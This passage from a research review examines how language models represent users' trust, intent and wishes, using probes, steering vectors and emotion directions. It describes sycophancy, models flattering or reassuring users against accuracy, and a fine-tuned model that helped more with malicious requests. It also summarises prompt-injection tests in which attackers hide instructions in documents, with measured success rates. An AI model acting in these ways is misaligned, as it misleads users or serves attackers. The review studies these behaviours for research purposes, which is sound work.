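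About 27,000 of the conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real chats. Because ordinary chats contain few hostile or adversarial users, Holmov and colleagues added 31,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of attempts to get chatbots to break their safety rules.

### Reading and editing the beliefs

The table below gives the results for the three models. Macro-F1 measures a probe's accuracy, counting rare and common values equally. A perfect score is 1, and chance is about 0.34 here. The last three columns show how often a push towards another value flipped the model's answer about the user.

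| Model | Macro-F1 from the 128 numbers | Macro-F1 from the full activation | Flipped by editing the 128 numbers | Flipped by steering the full activation | Flipped by a random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The compression loses little of the information a probe could read, and the edits work better than ordinary steering in every model. The comparison with steering favours the new method, though, because its write map was trained to change exactly these answers. In Llama, replacing the learned write map with a random one gave worse results in 85 of 86 comparisons. Where the edit is made therefore matters, as one would expect, since the map was trained to find an effective place. As with other trained directions, the model may not use that place in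 its own computation.

The edits also flipped 37% of Llama's answers about other attributes. Some of these changes may be sensible inferences, since a user who becomes hostile probably also becomes angrier. But with so many other answers changing, it is hard to isolate the effect of distrust.

### Stated and inferred attitudes

Many earlier studies gave the model an explicit cue, such as a sentence in which the user states an attribute. Holmov and colleagues built 15,000 prompts of this kind, including one in which the user says "I don't really trust AI answers" and then asks for ways to save energy. In Llama, a probe trained on these prompts had a macro-F1 of 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on the collected conversations, where the task was to predict the model's own beliefs. In the other two models, the score fell from 0.98 to about 0.40, which isn't much better than guessing.

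The probe could have reached 0.99 just by recognising the sentences. Each attribute value had only four fixed phrasings, and although the researchers held back some tasks for testing, the same phrasings appeared in both training and testing.

Transfer was better in the opposite direction, from the collected conversations to the explicit prompts. Probes trained on the conversations scored 0.70 on conversations and 0.72 on the explicit prompts in Llama, 0.72 and 0.58 in Qwen, and 0.70 and 0.65 in OLMo. This suggests that the models' representations of stated and inferred attitudes probably have something in common, which a probe trained on stock sentences can miss. Synthetic data can transfer better than the stock sentences did, as when Chen and colleagues trained gender probes on whole generated conversations and tested them on Reddit comments.

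In the canal case, a distrust probe trained on "I don't trust you" may well miss the user who never says so but asks for a source after every answer. Even the conversations that Holmov and colleagues call natural don't match that user well, because more than half of the collection consists of adversarial prompts.

### One axis for four attitudes

The hardest result to interpret is how similar the directions are. Holmov and colleagues compared four of them: from adversarial to benign intent, from sceptical to trusting, from low to high tolerance of errors, and from hostile to conversational. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.91, an angle of about 24 degrees. Pushing the model towards "this user distrusts AI" is therefore almost the same as pushing it towards "this user means harm".

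Holmov and colleagues conclude that the model organises these attributes along a single direction. That may be right, since a model could have one rough estimate of how difficult or dangerous a user is and use it whenever someone asks about trust, temper or motives. The model would then represent a polite sceptic and an abusive user somewhat similarly.

But the same cosine could come from the conversations even if the model kept the attributes completely apart. Suppose that intent and distrust lie along perpendicular axes and move the activation equally far, that each splits the conversations in half, and that the two labels agree in a fraction $p$ of conversations. Sceptical users are then mostly adversarial too, so the difference between the averages for sceptical and trusting users picks up some of the intent axis as well. With $r = 2p - 1$, the two measured directions are proportional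 to $(r, 1)$ and $(1, r)$, and their cosine is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{2r}{1 + r^2}.$$

The cosine is 0 when the labels are unrelated ($p$ = 0.5) and already 0.91 when they agree in 82% of conversations.

Agreement at that level seems quite possible. A model asked whether the author of a jailbreak attempt is adversarial, hostile and sceptical of AI may well give the unfavourable answer each time. Holmov and colleagues report frequencies for single attributes, which don't show how often the unfavourable answers coincide. All three models showed the shared axis, but they read the same conversations, so this replication doesn't rule out the problem.

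A researcher could also use the conversations to compare sceptical with trusting users only among those the model represents as benign, which would give a distrust direction uncontaminated by differences in intent. In the example with perpendicular axes, this would recover the distrust axis exactly. At a cosine of 0.91, about 17% of the squared length of the existing trust direction comes from a component perpendicular to the intent direction. If pushing along that component changed how much a model hedged, while a random push of the same size did not, the model would have some separate representation of distrust.

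### Refusals

Because the four directions nearly coincide, Holmov and colleagues used the intent direction to represent all of them when studying refusals. They gave Llama 390 prompts from a set of forbidden questions and recorded where each prompt placed the user along this direction. This position alone predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUC of 0.94.

In this test, almost all the evidence about the user comes from the forbidden question. A more harmful question makes the user look worse and also gives the model a better reason to refuse, so the axis could predict refusals just by tracking how harmful the question is. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.946 for a probe of harmful intent, but also found that a model can represent harmfulness without that information controlling whether it refuses.

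Holmov and colleagues also found that editing the user's inferred intent changed how often the model refused, while editing inferred gender had no more effect than a random edit. This is better evidence than the prediction because the request stayed the same. But it can't show that perceived intent is responsible, since editing intent is nearly the same as editing trust, error tolerance or hostility.

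Perceived bad intent doesn't always lead to more refusals. Kumar and colleagues gave their models requests written in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users attributed negative intent to 78% of the benign requests, compared with at most 2% for every other model. It helped slightly less than the original model with benign requests (scoring 0.79 for assistance, against 0.87) but far more with malicious ones (0.27 against 0.03). The documents may have taught it both that users mean harm and that assistants go along with it. Since suspicion led to refusal in one model and not in another, researchers can't identify a model's estimate of intent by its effect on refusals alone.

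Refusal rates can also miss differences in how suspiciously a model treats users. Zhong and colleagues scored Claude's replies to borderline requests separately for refusal and for suspicion, meaning that the model questioned the user's motive or demanded a justification. Claude refused well-known people in AI about as often as ordinary users, but suspicion varied much more from person to person. It was 7.3 percentage points lower than average for Amanda Askell and 14 points higher for Emily Bender, a linguist known for her criticism of language models. If Claude associates Bender with distrust of AI, a shared axis for distrust and bad intent would produce this result, but one striking name among 280 is weak evidence.

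### Asking the model what it believes

The user state is trained on the model's own answers and then shown to control those answers. Some of this apparent circularity is harmless, because a model's behaviour is the only standard for what it believes, and answering a question is behaviour. The training could also have failed. If the activation at the end of the conversation had contained nothing relevant to the user's trust, no choice of $A$ and $B$ would have let the student match the model's answers for different users.

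A model that can answer a question about the user's trust may not use an estimate of that trust when nobody asks. It might not judge the user's trust at all until the question comes. The vector could then carry only the evidence, such as a sarcastic remark and two disputed dates, which the student interprets when it reads the question. The flip rates come from the same kind of question that the maps were trained on, so they measure control over what the model says about the user, not how it treats the user. Holmov and colleagues also give a few examples of edits that changed a story's protagonist or a film recommendation. These examples and the refusals are the only results that don't depend on asking the model about the user, and none of them concerns hedging.

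A model's answers can also be a poor guide to what it represents. In a forum post, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a model's activations strongly encoded the user's age group, but the model usually said "child" when asked to guess it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) reports that a decoder using activations detected jailbreaks and secret hints better than asking the model did. A model's stated expectations may also not match its behavior. In one of Kumar and colleagues' trust games, one copy of a model was trained on flattering accounts of users and another on unflattering ones. Both said they expected about $15 back from a partner with a good record, but one sent $8.60 on average and the other $3.70, so a state derived from their stated expectations would not have distinguished them.

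Choi and colleagues used revealed beliefs instead of self-report. For distrust, a judge might look at whether the chatbot offers sources or invites the user to check. But this is still circular, in a different way, because hedging can't be both the evidence that the belief exists and the effect that the belief explains. A researcher would have to define the belief by some behaviours and test it on others.

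The model's judgements of trust are also among its least certain. Holmov and colleagues measured uncertainty by normalised entropy,

$$H = -\frac{\sum_k b_k \log b_k}{\log K},$$

where $K$ is the number of options. It is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it is evenly divided. For at least one model, it was 0.89 for trust and 0.96 for error tolerance. With two options, these values correspond to beliefs of about 69% to 31% and 62% to 38%. For intent, the lowest value was 0.16, or about 98% to 2%.

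Some of the apparent doubt may come from the format. The options change places between versions, so a model that always chose the first letter, whichever option it stood for, would get an entropy of 1. Agreement between versions was above 90% for intent, compared with an average of 72–78% over all attributes.

Trust and error tolerance may have seemed so controllable because weakly held beliefs are easy to overturn. Edits flipped these two attributes 86–100% of the time in all three models, more consistently than any others. Moving a belief of 69% past 50% takes a shift of only 0.8 in log-odds, whereas a belief of 98% takes 3.9. The test also included conversations where the leading option led by as little as five percentage points. Across all attributes in Llama, the average change in probability was 0.31, so a flip rate of 78% doesn't mean that the edits reversed strongly held beliefs.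 A model's reply may also depend very little on a weakly held belief.

### Whether the model trusts the user

A user's trust in a chatbot is different from the chatbot's trust in the user, since someone may distrust a chatbot and still be reliable. Research on "trust" in language models often examines the model's trust in others, so its findings don't automatically apply to a user's distrust of a chatbot.

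In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) trained a separate probe on each attention head of three models to classify how trustworthy a text seems. They used 1,400 accounts of shopping experiences that human readers had rated for trustworthiness. The best probes classified about 67% of the accounts correctly in Llama and Mistral, and 62% in Qwen. The Qwen result is close to what chance alone would produce, because the best of 784 probes guessing at random on 280 test accounts, split evenly between high and low trust, would score a little under 60%.

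Yeo and colleagues asked the models to judge whether each review seemed trustworthy and to answer "high" or "low". They took the activations from the last token before the answer, so a probe may have detected the answer the model was about to give. The results can't show whether a model assesses trustworthiness when it is doing another task. Yeo and colleagues also didn't steer the activations or remove anything from them, so their study doesn't show whether information about trustworthiness changes what a model writes.

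*TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger et al., 2026) did test that link. It used Claude Opus 5 to generate 2,000 conversations, each with two possible final replies. Both replies do what the user asked, but only one relies on a claim that the model can't check. In one conversation, a user wants to book a gardening crew for a park, and the chatbot points out that the park is closed that day. The user picks the next day and says the park is definitely open. The trusting reply confirms the booking, while the distrustful one makes a provisional booking and asks the user to check the park's calendar. The distrustful reply is similar to the hedge in the canal example. Because both replies help the user, they don't differ in whether the model refuses.

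The conversations cover three grounds for trusting someone: ability, benevolence and integrity. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) points out that these can vary independently. A user may mean well but often get dates wrong, so a model could sensibly doubt what the user says without suspecting bad intent.

Lasnier and colleagues trained steering vectors that made a trusting reply more likely when added and a distrustful reply more likely when subtracted. One set acted only on the user's last message, before the model began to reply. In all six models tested, the vectors changed how much the replies relied on the user's claims. Another language model compared the replies, and its judgements matched human ones in 78% of 60 cases. Vectors trained separately on English, Chinese, Spanish and French versions of the data pointed in fairly similar directions (cosine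 similarities between 0.56 and 0.64), so they don't depend only on English phrases such as "please double-check".

The vectors were almost perpendicular to known directions for refusal and sycophancy, with average cosines below 0.02. This is poor evidence that distrust is distinct from them, because the vectors for the user's message and those for the model's reply were also nearly perpendicular to each other, with cosines from −0.06 to 0.17, although both change trust. A small angle between two directions can still be a sign of a shared concept.

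The behavioural evidence is stronger. In tests where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads, steering Qwen3.5-9B towards distrust cut the attacker's success rate from 14.3% to 1.1% when the researchers applied the steering to both the user's messages and the material containing the instructions. Applying it to the user's messages alone raised the rate to 21.2%. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that a model that trusts its user less may rely more on other sources. General caution would have protected the model in both cases, so the steering vector seems to affect trust in a particular source.

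The experiment doesn't show that the model forms such a state by itself. The two replies in each pair follow the same conversation, so the training never compares a reliable user with an unreliable one. The vector might simply make the model's replies more cautious. Lasnier and colleagues acknowledge that it may capture related features such as doubt. A useful check would be to measure, without applying the vector, whether the model's activations move along it when a user's story starts to contradict itself.

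### Separating distrust from bad intent

A better experiment would vary the user's distrust and intent independently and keep the question the same. The question should be harmless, so that its content gives the model no reason to refuse. Before asking when the Suez Canal opened, the user might write one of four messages:

| | Benign intent | Bad intent |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts chatbots | "Chatbots never let me down. I'm writing a quiz for my class." | "Chatbots never let me down. I'm faking an old canal share to sell as real." |
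| Distrusts chatbots | "Chatbots have misled me before. I'm writing a quiz for my class." | "Chatbots have misled me before. I'm faking an old canal share to sell as real." |

The distrust direction would be the difference between the rows, computed within each column and then averaged. The intent direction would be the difference between the columns, computed within each row. Because every combination appears equally often, the choice of conversations would not mix one direction into the other. If their cosine were still near 0.91, the model would be representing distrust and malice in much the same way.

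The messages blame other chatbots for failed answers so that the model isn't reacting to failures of its own. Tone also needs to be controlled, because users can be polite or hostile whether or not they trust the model. Writing a polite and a hostile version of each message would give eight kinds of user and separate hostility from trust and intent.

These messages state the user's attitude outright, the kind of cue that misled the probes in Holmov and colleagues' study. So the directions would also have to predict distrust and intent in real conversations. People should label those conversations, because a model that confuses distrust with intent would also confuse them in its labels. Kumar and colleagues' requests offer a more natural way to vary intent, since five earlier requests from the same invented user imply a purpose without stating it.

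The researcher would then steer the model along each direction and count how often it shows certain behaviours. Perceived distrust should lead it to hedge, offer sources and invite the user to check the date, while perceived bad intent should lead it to ask what the date is for or to decline. If steering along each direction changed mainly the behaviours predicted for it, the model would have two estimates with different uses. If steering along either direction changed both sets of behaviours equally, one general wariness would explain the results better, and chatbots might be treating people who double-check their answers as if they had bad intent.

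The removal test would then have to reset the model's estimate of distrust in a conversation with a distrustful user without changing its estimate of intent. That may not be possible in every model. Yan and colleagues managed such selective removal only in some cases, even with demographic cues, which are probably easier to tell apart than distrust and malice.

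## The assumption that the user wants validation

A model's assumption about what a user wants may shape its replies as much as its assumption about how the user feels. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Does this email sound okay? I'm worried I came off annoying." If the model interprets this as a request for comfort, it will probably reply that the email is fine, but if it interprets it as a request for editing, it might point out that the email complains about the same delay twice.

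*Sycophancy* means agreeing with, flattering or reassuring a user when an accurate response would not. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) argue that models do this because they wrongly assume that users want reassurance. (Holmov and colleagues' list of attributes included a similar one, whether the user wants truth or confirmation.) Shifting a model's activations along directions linked to these assumptions changes how much it reassures people. But the directions may not represent assumptions about what the user wants, because a direction for warm writing could have much the same effect.

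### Asking models what they assume

Cheng and colleagues elicited assumptions in two ways. In the open-ended method, they asked a model for three possible "mental models" of the user, each with a probability, before it replied. For a user who felt left out because a friend hadn't invited them to her wedding, Llama 3.3 70B gave a 50% probability that the user was hurt and wanted validation, 30% that they were confused and wanted an explanation, and 20% that they were angry and wanted empathy.

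The structured method asks for scores from 0 to 1 on nine fixed dimensions. Here are GPT-4o's scores for someone whose boyfriend had deleted every photo of them, with the effect that Cheng and colleagues expected each assumption to have:

| Assumption about the user | Expected effect on sycophancy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wants emotional support | More | 0.85 |
| Wants validation | More | 0.8 |
| Knows more about the situation than the model | More | 0.7 |
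| Is right | More | 0.6 |
| Wants to belong to a group | More | 0.4 |
| Wants company | More | 0.2 |
| Wants information and guidance | Less | 0.7 |
| Wants an objective view | Less | 0.5 |
| Wants practical help | Less | 0.1 |

The prompts came from six collections. Three consist of personal questions: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum AmITheAsshole whose writers were in the wrong, and 800 messages about conflicts with other people. Two contain factual questions, one with trivia questions that include suggested answers and the other with medical questions that rest on a false belief about cancer. The sixth, WildChat, served as a sample of ordinary use. The three smallest of the nine models couldn't follow the required format, which left Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, and two models each from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, all released in 2024 or 2025.

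"Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the open-ended answers about the three personal collections. It appeared in 12–16% of those answers on average, and in more than a quarter of GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers about the Reddit posts. "Seeking confirmation" was among the most common phrases for trivia, and "creative writing" was the most common for WildChat.

These counts don't show that the assumption is mistaken or that it affects the reply. People who ask strangers whether they behaved badly often do want to hear that they didn't, and human annotators rated the accuracy of GPT-4o's mental models at 4.3 out of 5 on average. In the structured scores, the higher a model rated the user's desire for emotional support, the more emotional validation it offered (an average rank correlation of 0.62). But asking for the scores sometimes made the replies more sycophantic. Cheng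 and colleagues take this as a sign that assumptions shape behaviour. It could equally be that writing "the user is seeking reassurance" leads a model to write something reassuring next, whatever state it was in before.

### Training the assumption probes

To find a state that exists without the question, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes on two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over the $T$ tokens of a user's prompt, and fitted a direction $v$ and a constant $b$ to predict the score $y$ for one assumption:

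$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad \hat y = v \cdot \bar h + b.$$

The researchers trained each probe on 8,000 prompts, used another 2,000 to choose the layer, and tested on 2,500 more. The chosen layer was usually in the middle of the model. On average, the probes explained 64% of the variance in the scores for the 70B model and 50% for the 8B model. They predicted the emotional support scores best, explaining 91% and 77% of the variance. Some of this accuracy could come from distinguishing Reddit posts from trivia questions, so the researchers also tested how well the probes separated high from low scores within each collection of prompts. The AUC was still 0.81–0.85 for the larger model and 0.72–0.81 for the smaller.

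The scores often came from a model other than the one being probed. Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 70B each scored the prompts for both sets of probes, and Llama 8B scored them only for its own probes. This gives seven probes for each of the nine assumptions, or 63 in total. The 8B model's activations predicted Llama 70B's scores better than they predicted its own (AUC 0.81 against 0.72), probably because the smaller model is bad at putting assumptions into words. Many of the 8B model's probes therefore detect a property that it encodes and another model would call "seeking support", which doesn't establish whether the 8B model itself assumes that the user is seeking support.

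The researchers also tested whether the probes respond only to emotional vocabulary. They took 300 prompts and added either "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" or the same sentence with "not" in it, and used similar pairs for the other assumptions. Scores moved in the expected direction for 61 of the 63 probes. Since the two versions share nearly all their words, vocabulary alone can't easily explain this result. But the added sentence also works as an instruction about how to reply, so it would also affect an internal state that prepares the model to write gently.

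### What steering did

Cheng and colleagues then added multiples of $v$, from −4 to 4, to the activations while the models wrote. A judge model rated the replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of *social sycophancy*: emotional validation, indirectness (making suggestions in place of clear statements), and framing (accepting a premise that the reply ought to challenge).

For four of the assumptions, the table counts how many of the seven probes changed the ratings significantly when the researchers strengthened the assumption:

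| Assumption strengthened | Emotional validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wants emotional support | 7 up | 7 up | No change |
| User is right | 2 up | 1 down | 3 up |
| User wants information and guidance | 7 down | 2 up, 1 down | 6 down |
| User wants an objective view | No change | 6 up | No change |

The counts are based on rank correlations, which measure how consistently a rating moved with the strength of the push, not how far it moved. Cheng and colleagues say the overall difference for framing was small.

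The probes for validation-seeking, the assumption that prompted the hypothesis, were less consistent than those for emotional support. At least six of the seven raised emotional validation. Two lowered the indirectness rating and another raised it, even though all three came from the same 8B model and differed only in which model had supplied the scores. Three directions with such different effects can't all be that model's single representation of a user wanting validation.

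The effects on how the model handled facts were weak. Pushing the 70B model towards the assumption "the user knows more than I do" lowered its accuracy on trivia, but most other assumptions changed neither its tendency to give in to wrong answers nor its handling of false beliefs about cancer. This is reasonable if correcting a patient requires knowledge of oncology as well as a willingness to correct them.

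The researchers scored the steered replies with a reward model, a network trained to rate reply quality. Within the range they tested, steering lowered the score by at most 0.008, or about 10%. They also trained probes on sycophancy itself, using the ratings of the replies as labels. Steering with those probes reduced sycophancy about as well but lowered the score by up to 0.03, more than half. Cheng and colleagues conclude that assumptions mediate sycophancy. The smaller drop in score makes their assumption directions the better tool, but it is not evidence of mediation. Such evidence would require the removal test, with a plea for reassurance left in the prompt.

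They report no comparison with random directions, which matters because steering in a random direction can also change sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) steered two models with ten random vectors as a control. These had little effect on Gemma 2 27B but made Qwen 3 32B less sycophantic on average. The vectors under test, which push a model towards a critical role such as Skeptic, reduced Qwen's sycophancy by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more than the random average. Random steering is unlikely to explain the effects of the emotional-support probes, which reversed with the sign of the push, but it could account for part of the less regular results.

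Cheng and colleagues also asked the steered models to state their assumptions again, which helps test whether steering changes a belief. If a push makes a model believe that the user wants emotional support, the model should score that assumption higher. Stated scores moved in the direction of the push for 17 of the 27 probes in the 70B model and 15 of the 36 in the 8B model. In the 70B model, the assumption that the user wants information and guidance had one of the two weakest results, although pushing along that direction reliably made replies less validating. Models often report their internal states badly, so this doesn't refute the belief account, but this push has some of the most useful effects on replies and is also one of the hardest to identify as a change in belief.

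### The prediction that failed

Pushing a model toward thinking that its user wants an objective view made its replies more indirect for six of the seven probes, even though this assumption should make it less sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model pushed away from objectivity becomes more opinionated, and therefore more direct.

The rating scale may be partly responsible. The judge is instructed to score "Here are some steps you can consider" as indirect and "You have to stop spending money on unnecessary things" as direct, so balanced advice would score as indirect even if it flattered no one. However, the same push also made models more likely to give in to a user's wrong answer on trivia, and worse at correcting false beliefs about cancer. Those effects are small, but they were not measured with the indirectness scale.

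The objectivity direction might instead represent a measured, impersonal and noncommittal writing style. People writing in that style offer suggestions, and might also hesitate to call a wrong answer wrong. This is one of the few cases where the two accounts make opposite predictions, since a belief that the user wants objectivity should make replies plainer, while an evasive style should make them vaguer. The result fits the style account, but it concerns only one of the nine assumptions, and the probes for that assumption were among the least accurate.

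After seeing this result, Cheng and colleagues dropped objectivity from the group of assumptions expected to reduce sycophancy. Of the two left, the assumption about practical help raised emotional validation with two probes and lowered it with two others. The group's reported effect therefore comes mostly from the other assumption, that the user wants information and guidance.

### What people expect from an AI

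Cheng and colleagues suggest that models assume people want reassurance because the models learn from conversations between humans, where the assumption is often right, and don't adjust for people wanting something else from a machine.

They tested half of this on crowdworkers. One group read questions and said whether the asker was mainly seeking information, esteem (such as reassurance) or emotional support. The other group imagined putting the same questions to an AI system and said which of the three they would mainly expect. On 50 of the Reddit posts, 68% of the first group's answers were esteem or emotional support, compared with 54% of the second group's. The gap was wider, 94% to 58%, on 48 questions written to invite reassurance, such as the one about the annoying email. The two groups hardly differed on matching questions that asked for a plain assessment.

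Part of the gap may come from the wording. The first group judged what someone else was *seeking*, while the second judged what they would *expect* themselves, and a person can want comfort from a chatbot without expecting to get it. A follow-up on 90 prompts avoided this problem by asking annotators what the author wanted, with the text described as either "a message" or "a user message to an AI". Annotators again saw more desire for information and practical help when the message was described as written to an AI. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that expectations may differ from preferences.

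The models rated the reassurance-fishing questions 0.83 on average for validation-seeking, even though the prompt described the models as AI assistants. This is consistent with the models applying human norms to these questions. But even in the AI condition, more than half of the answers were esteem or emotional support. It is reasonable for a model to assume that a hurt user wants comfort. The response is sycophantic when the model comforts a user who needed to hear that they were wrong.

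### A belief about the user or a warm manner

The main rival explanation is that the probes have found a direction for warm, agreeable writing. Messages that express hurt suggest that the user wants comfort, and they also tend to come before gentle replies. A probe trained on such messages could pick up either the model's assumption about the user or the tone of the reply it is about to write.

*Persona vectors* are a useful contrast because they capture the model's own traits. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 for traits that include sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method. Researchers put the same questions to a model twice, with one instruction to show the trait and another to suppress it. A judge model discards replies that don't follow the instruction or don't make sense. The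 persona vector is the difference between the average activations over the tokens of the remaining replies,

$$p = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}.$$

Because the questions are the same on both sides, $p$ shouldn't contain much information about the user. The assumption probes instead come from a setup where the user's message varies and the model's manner can vary with it.

Manner alone can make a model sycophantic. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers had replies rewritten to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve every fact, and models trained for warmth became less accurate and more sycophantic. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 open models personas that were more or less agreeable. Agreeable personas were more sycophantic in some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and much less so in others.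 Neither result needs any change in what the model believes about its users. (Steering a model along directions for emotions can affect sycophancy too.)

Cheng and colleagues read the assumption from the user's prompt, before the model had written anything, which is some evidence that it is a belief. But they steered the model while it was generating its reply, when steering could directly raise the odds of words like "understandable".

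Kumar and colleagues found some contrary evidence when they put 300 requests for advice to their copies of Qwen3-32B, using Cheng and colleagues' prompts. The copy trained on exploitative users was the most inclined to say that the user wanted validation rather than objectivity, yet its replies were the least sycophantic on all three measures. In one case it described the user as looking for "emotional leverage". So a model's stated assumption about the user is more than a forecast of how warm its reply will be. The result also limits Cheng and colleagues' account, because the belief that a user wants validation leads a model to flatter them only if it is disposed to give that validation.

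### Separating kinds of sycophancy

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used steering and removal to separate three behaviours, which is close to what this dispute requires. A model shows sycophantic agreement if it agrees with a user who says that 18 − 12 = 5, even though it can give the right answer. It shows genuine agreement if it agrees with a user who says 6. Praise is a remark like "You are brilliant", whether or not the user's claim is right.

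Directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise were each computed as a difference between average activations. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to 0.07. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 17 percentage points on average across layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviours changed by only 1 point.

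The two kinds of agreement are less clearly separate than these figures suggest. Before steering, the model agreed with every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones, so the researchers could only push sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single direction for agreeing with the user would have given the same results. Pushing it up would add agreement with false claims, since agreement with true ones was already at its maximum, and pushing it down would mostly reduce agreement with true claims. A harder set of questions provides a better test, because the model agreed with misinformation in about half of its replies and with true claims in only 6%, so neither rate was at its limit. Steering sycophantic agreement still changed it 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) gives less support for separating the two,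 because its steering direction overlapped almost equally with the activations for sycophantic agreement and those for agreement with facts.

The separation of praise from agreement is more convincing, because praise could have risen when the researchers steered agreement, but it didn't. Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the directions for the other two behaviours from the activations before steering the third, and the steering remained selective. They didn't study emotional validation, the kind of sycophancy that assumption steering changes most reliably.

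Other work traces agreement with wrong answers to particular attention heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that patching four heads in Llama-3.1-8B from a plain run cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Researchers have not yet run this kind of removal test on assumption probes. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found that influential heads attend unusually strongly to the words in which a user expresses doubt. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), the heads that mattered for sycophancy overlapped with those that mattered for lying. These findings suggest that a model that agrees with a wrong answer may be responding to the user while still representing the right one. They don't show whether the model also estimates what the user wants.

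### The comparison nobody has made

The obvious way to separate a belief from a manner is to measure how far their directions overlap and then remove the overlap. If $a$ is the assumption direction and $p$ the persona vector, both scaled to length one, the part of $a$ that has nothing to do with $p$ is

$$a_{\perp} = a - (a \cdot p)\,p.$$

When the cosine between $a$ and $p$ is 0.6, pushing the model 5 units along $a$ also moves it 3 units along $p$. If pushing it along $a_{\perp}$, the part of $a$ perpendicular to $p$, still made replies more validating, the effect would not depend on the movement along $p$.

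The comparison would need a persona vector for the right trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define the sycophantic trait as agreeing regardless of correctness, and the replies they used to compute their vectors rarely contained emotional validation. A small overlap between their sycophancy vector and an assumption about validation might therefore mean only that agreeing with someone differs from comforting them. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) provides better candidates, with persona vectors for "excessive validation" and "premature reassurance" in two open models.

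Even with the right vector, overlap alone could mislead in either direction. Kelkar and colleagues compared the ready-made role vectors with a vector built to control sycophancy. The two kinds were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.17, yet the role vectors for three critical characters achieved 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. As with Braun's steering vectors, a small overlap doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. Conversely, a real belief that the user wants comfort might produce a comforting reply by activating the warm manner. Removing that manner would then abolish the belief's effect, even though the belief was real.

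A crossed experiment avoids both problems. Cheng and colleagues' 48 pairs of questions already vary what the user wants while keeping the topic fixed, and persona-vector instructions already vary how warmly the model writes. Combining them gives four conditions, including one in which the user wants a blunt critique but the model is instructed to be warm to everyone. A state that represents the user's wishes should change with the question, and a state that represents warmth should change with the instruction. The researcher could then steer the state that represents the user's wishes, only at the tokens of the user's message, and check whether the reply changes.

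Cheng and colleagues do not report such a comparison, Kelkar and colleagues say they did not test Runjin Chen's vectors, and no other published work seems to have made one. An easier first step would be to test Kumar and colleagues' suspicious copy of Qwen, which assumes that users want validation but withholds it. If the extra training has not moved the directions that the probes measure, a probe for the belief should give high scores in that copy and a probe for warmth should give low ones.

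## Emotions attributed to the other speaker

To distinguish a model's belief about the user from the manner of its reply, researchers have to vary the two independently. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic did this for emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They found two sets of directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. One tracks the emotion of whoever is speaking, and the other tracks the emotion of the other person in the conversation. The second set is perhaps the closest researchers have come to finding an internal state that means "the person I am talking to is angry". However, most of the study's causal evidence comes from directions that resemble the first set.

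### Computing the directions

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had Claude write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour's fence, or 1,200 stories per emotion. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations and dialogue, and a direction computed from them can't simply detect a word such as "angry".

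They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear. If $\bar h_e$ is the average for all stories about emotion $e$, the direction for that emotion is

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar h_k.$$

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. To remove other confounds, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and computed their *principal components*, the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most. They took enough components $u_1, \dots, u_n$ to account for half of the variance, and deleted them from every emotion direction:

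$$v_e' = v_e - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (v_e \cdot u_i)\,u_i.$$

If the direction for anger were (3, 4, 2), and neutral dialogues varied mainly in the third number, the cleaned direction would be (3, 4, 0). This step can't remove a confound that appears only in emotional text, such as the short sentences of a panicking narrator. The main findings held without this step.

The cleaned directions respond to more than vocabulary. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, and only the dose changes. The direction for "terrified" was more active in the late layers at 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening dose, than at 1,000. Since the user reports feeling great at both doses, the direction reflects how frightening the situation is rather than how the user feels. An emotion direction's activity on a user's message therefore doesn't necessarily represent a belief about the user's feelings.

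### The user's emotion and the reply's emotion

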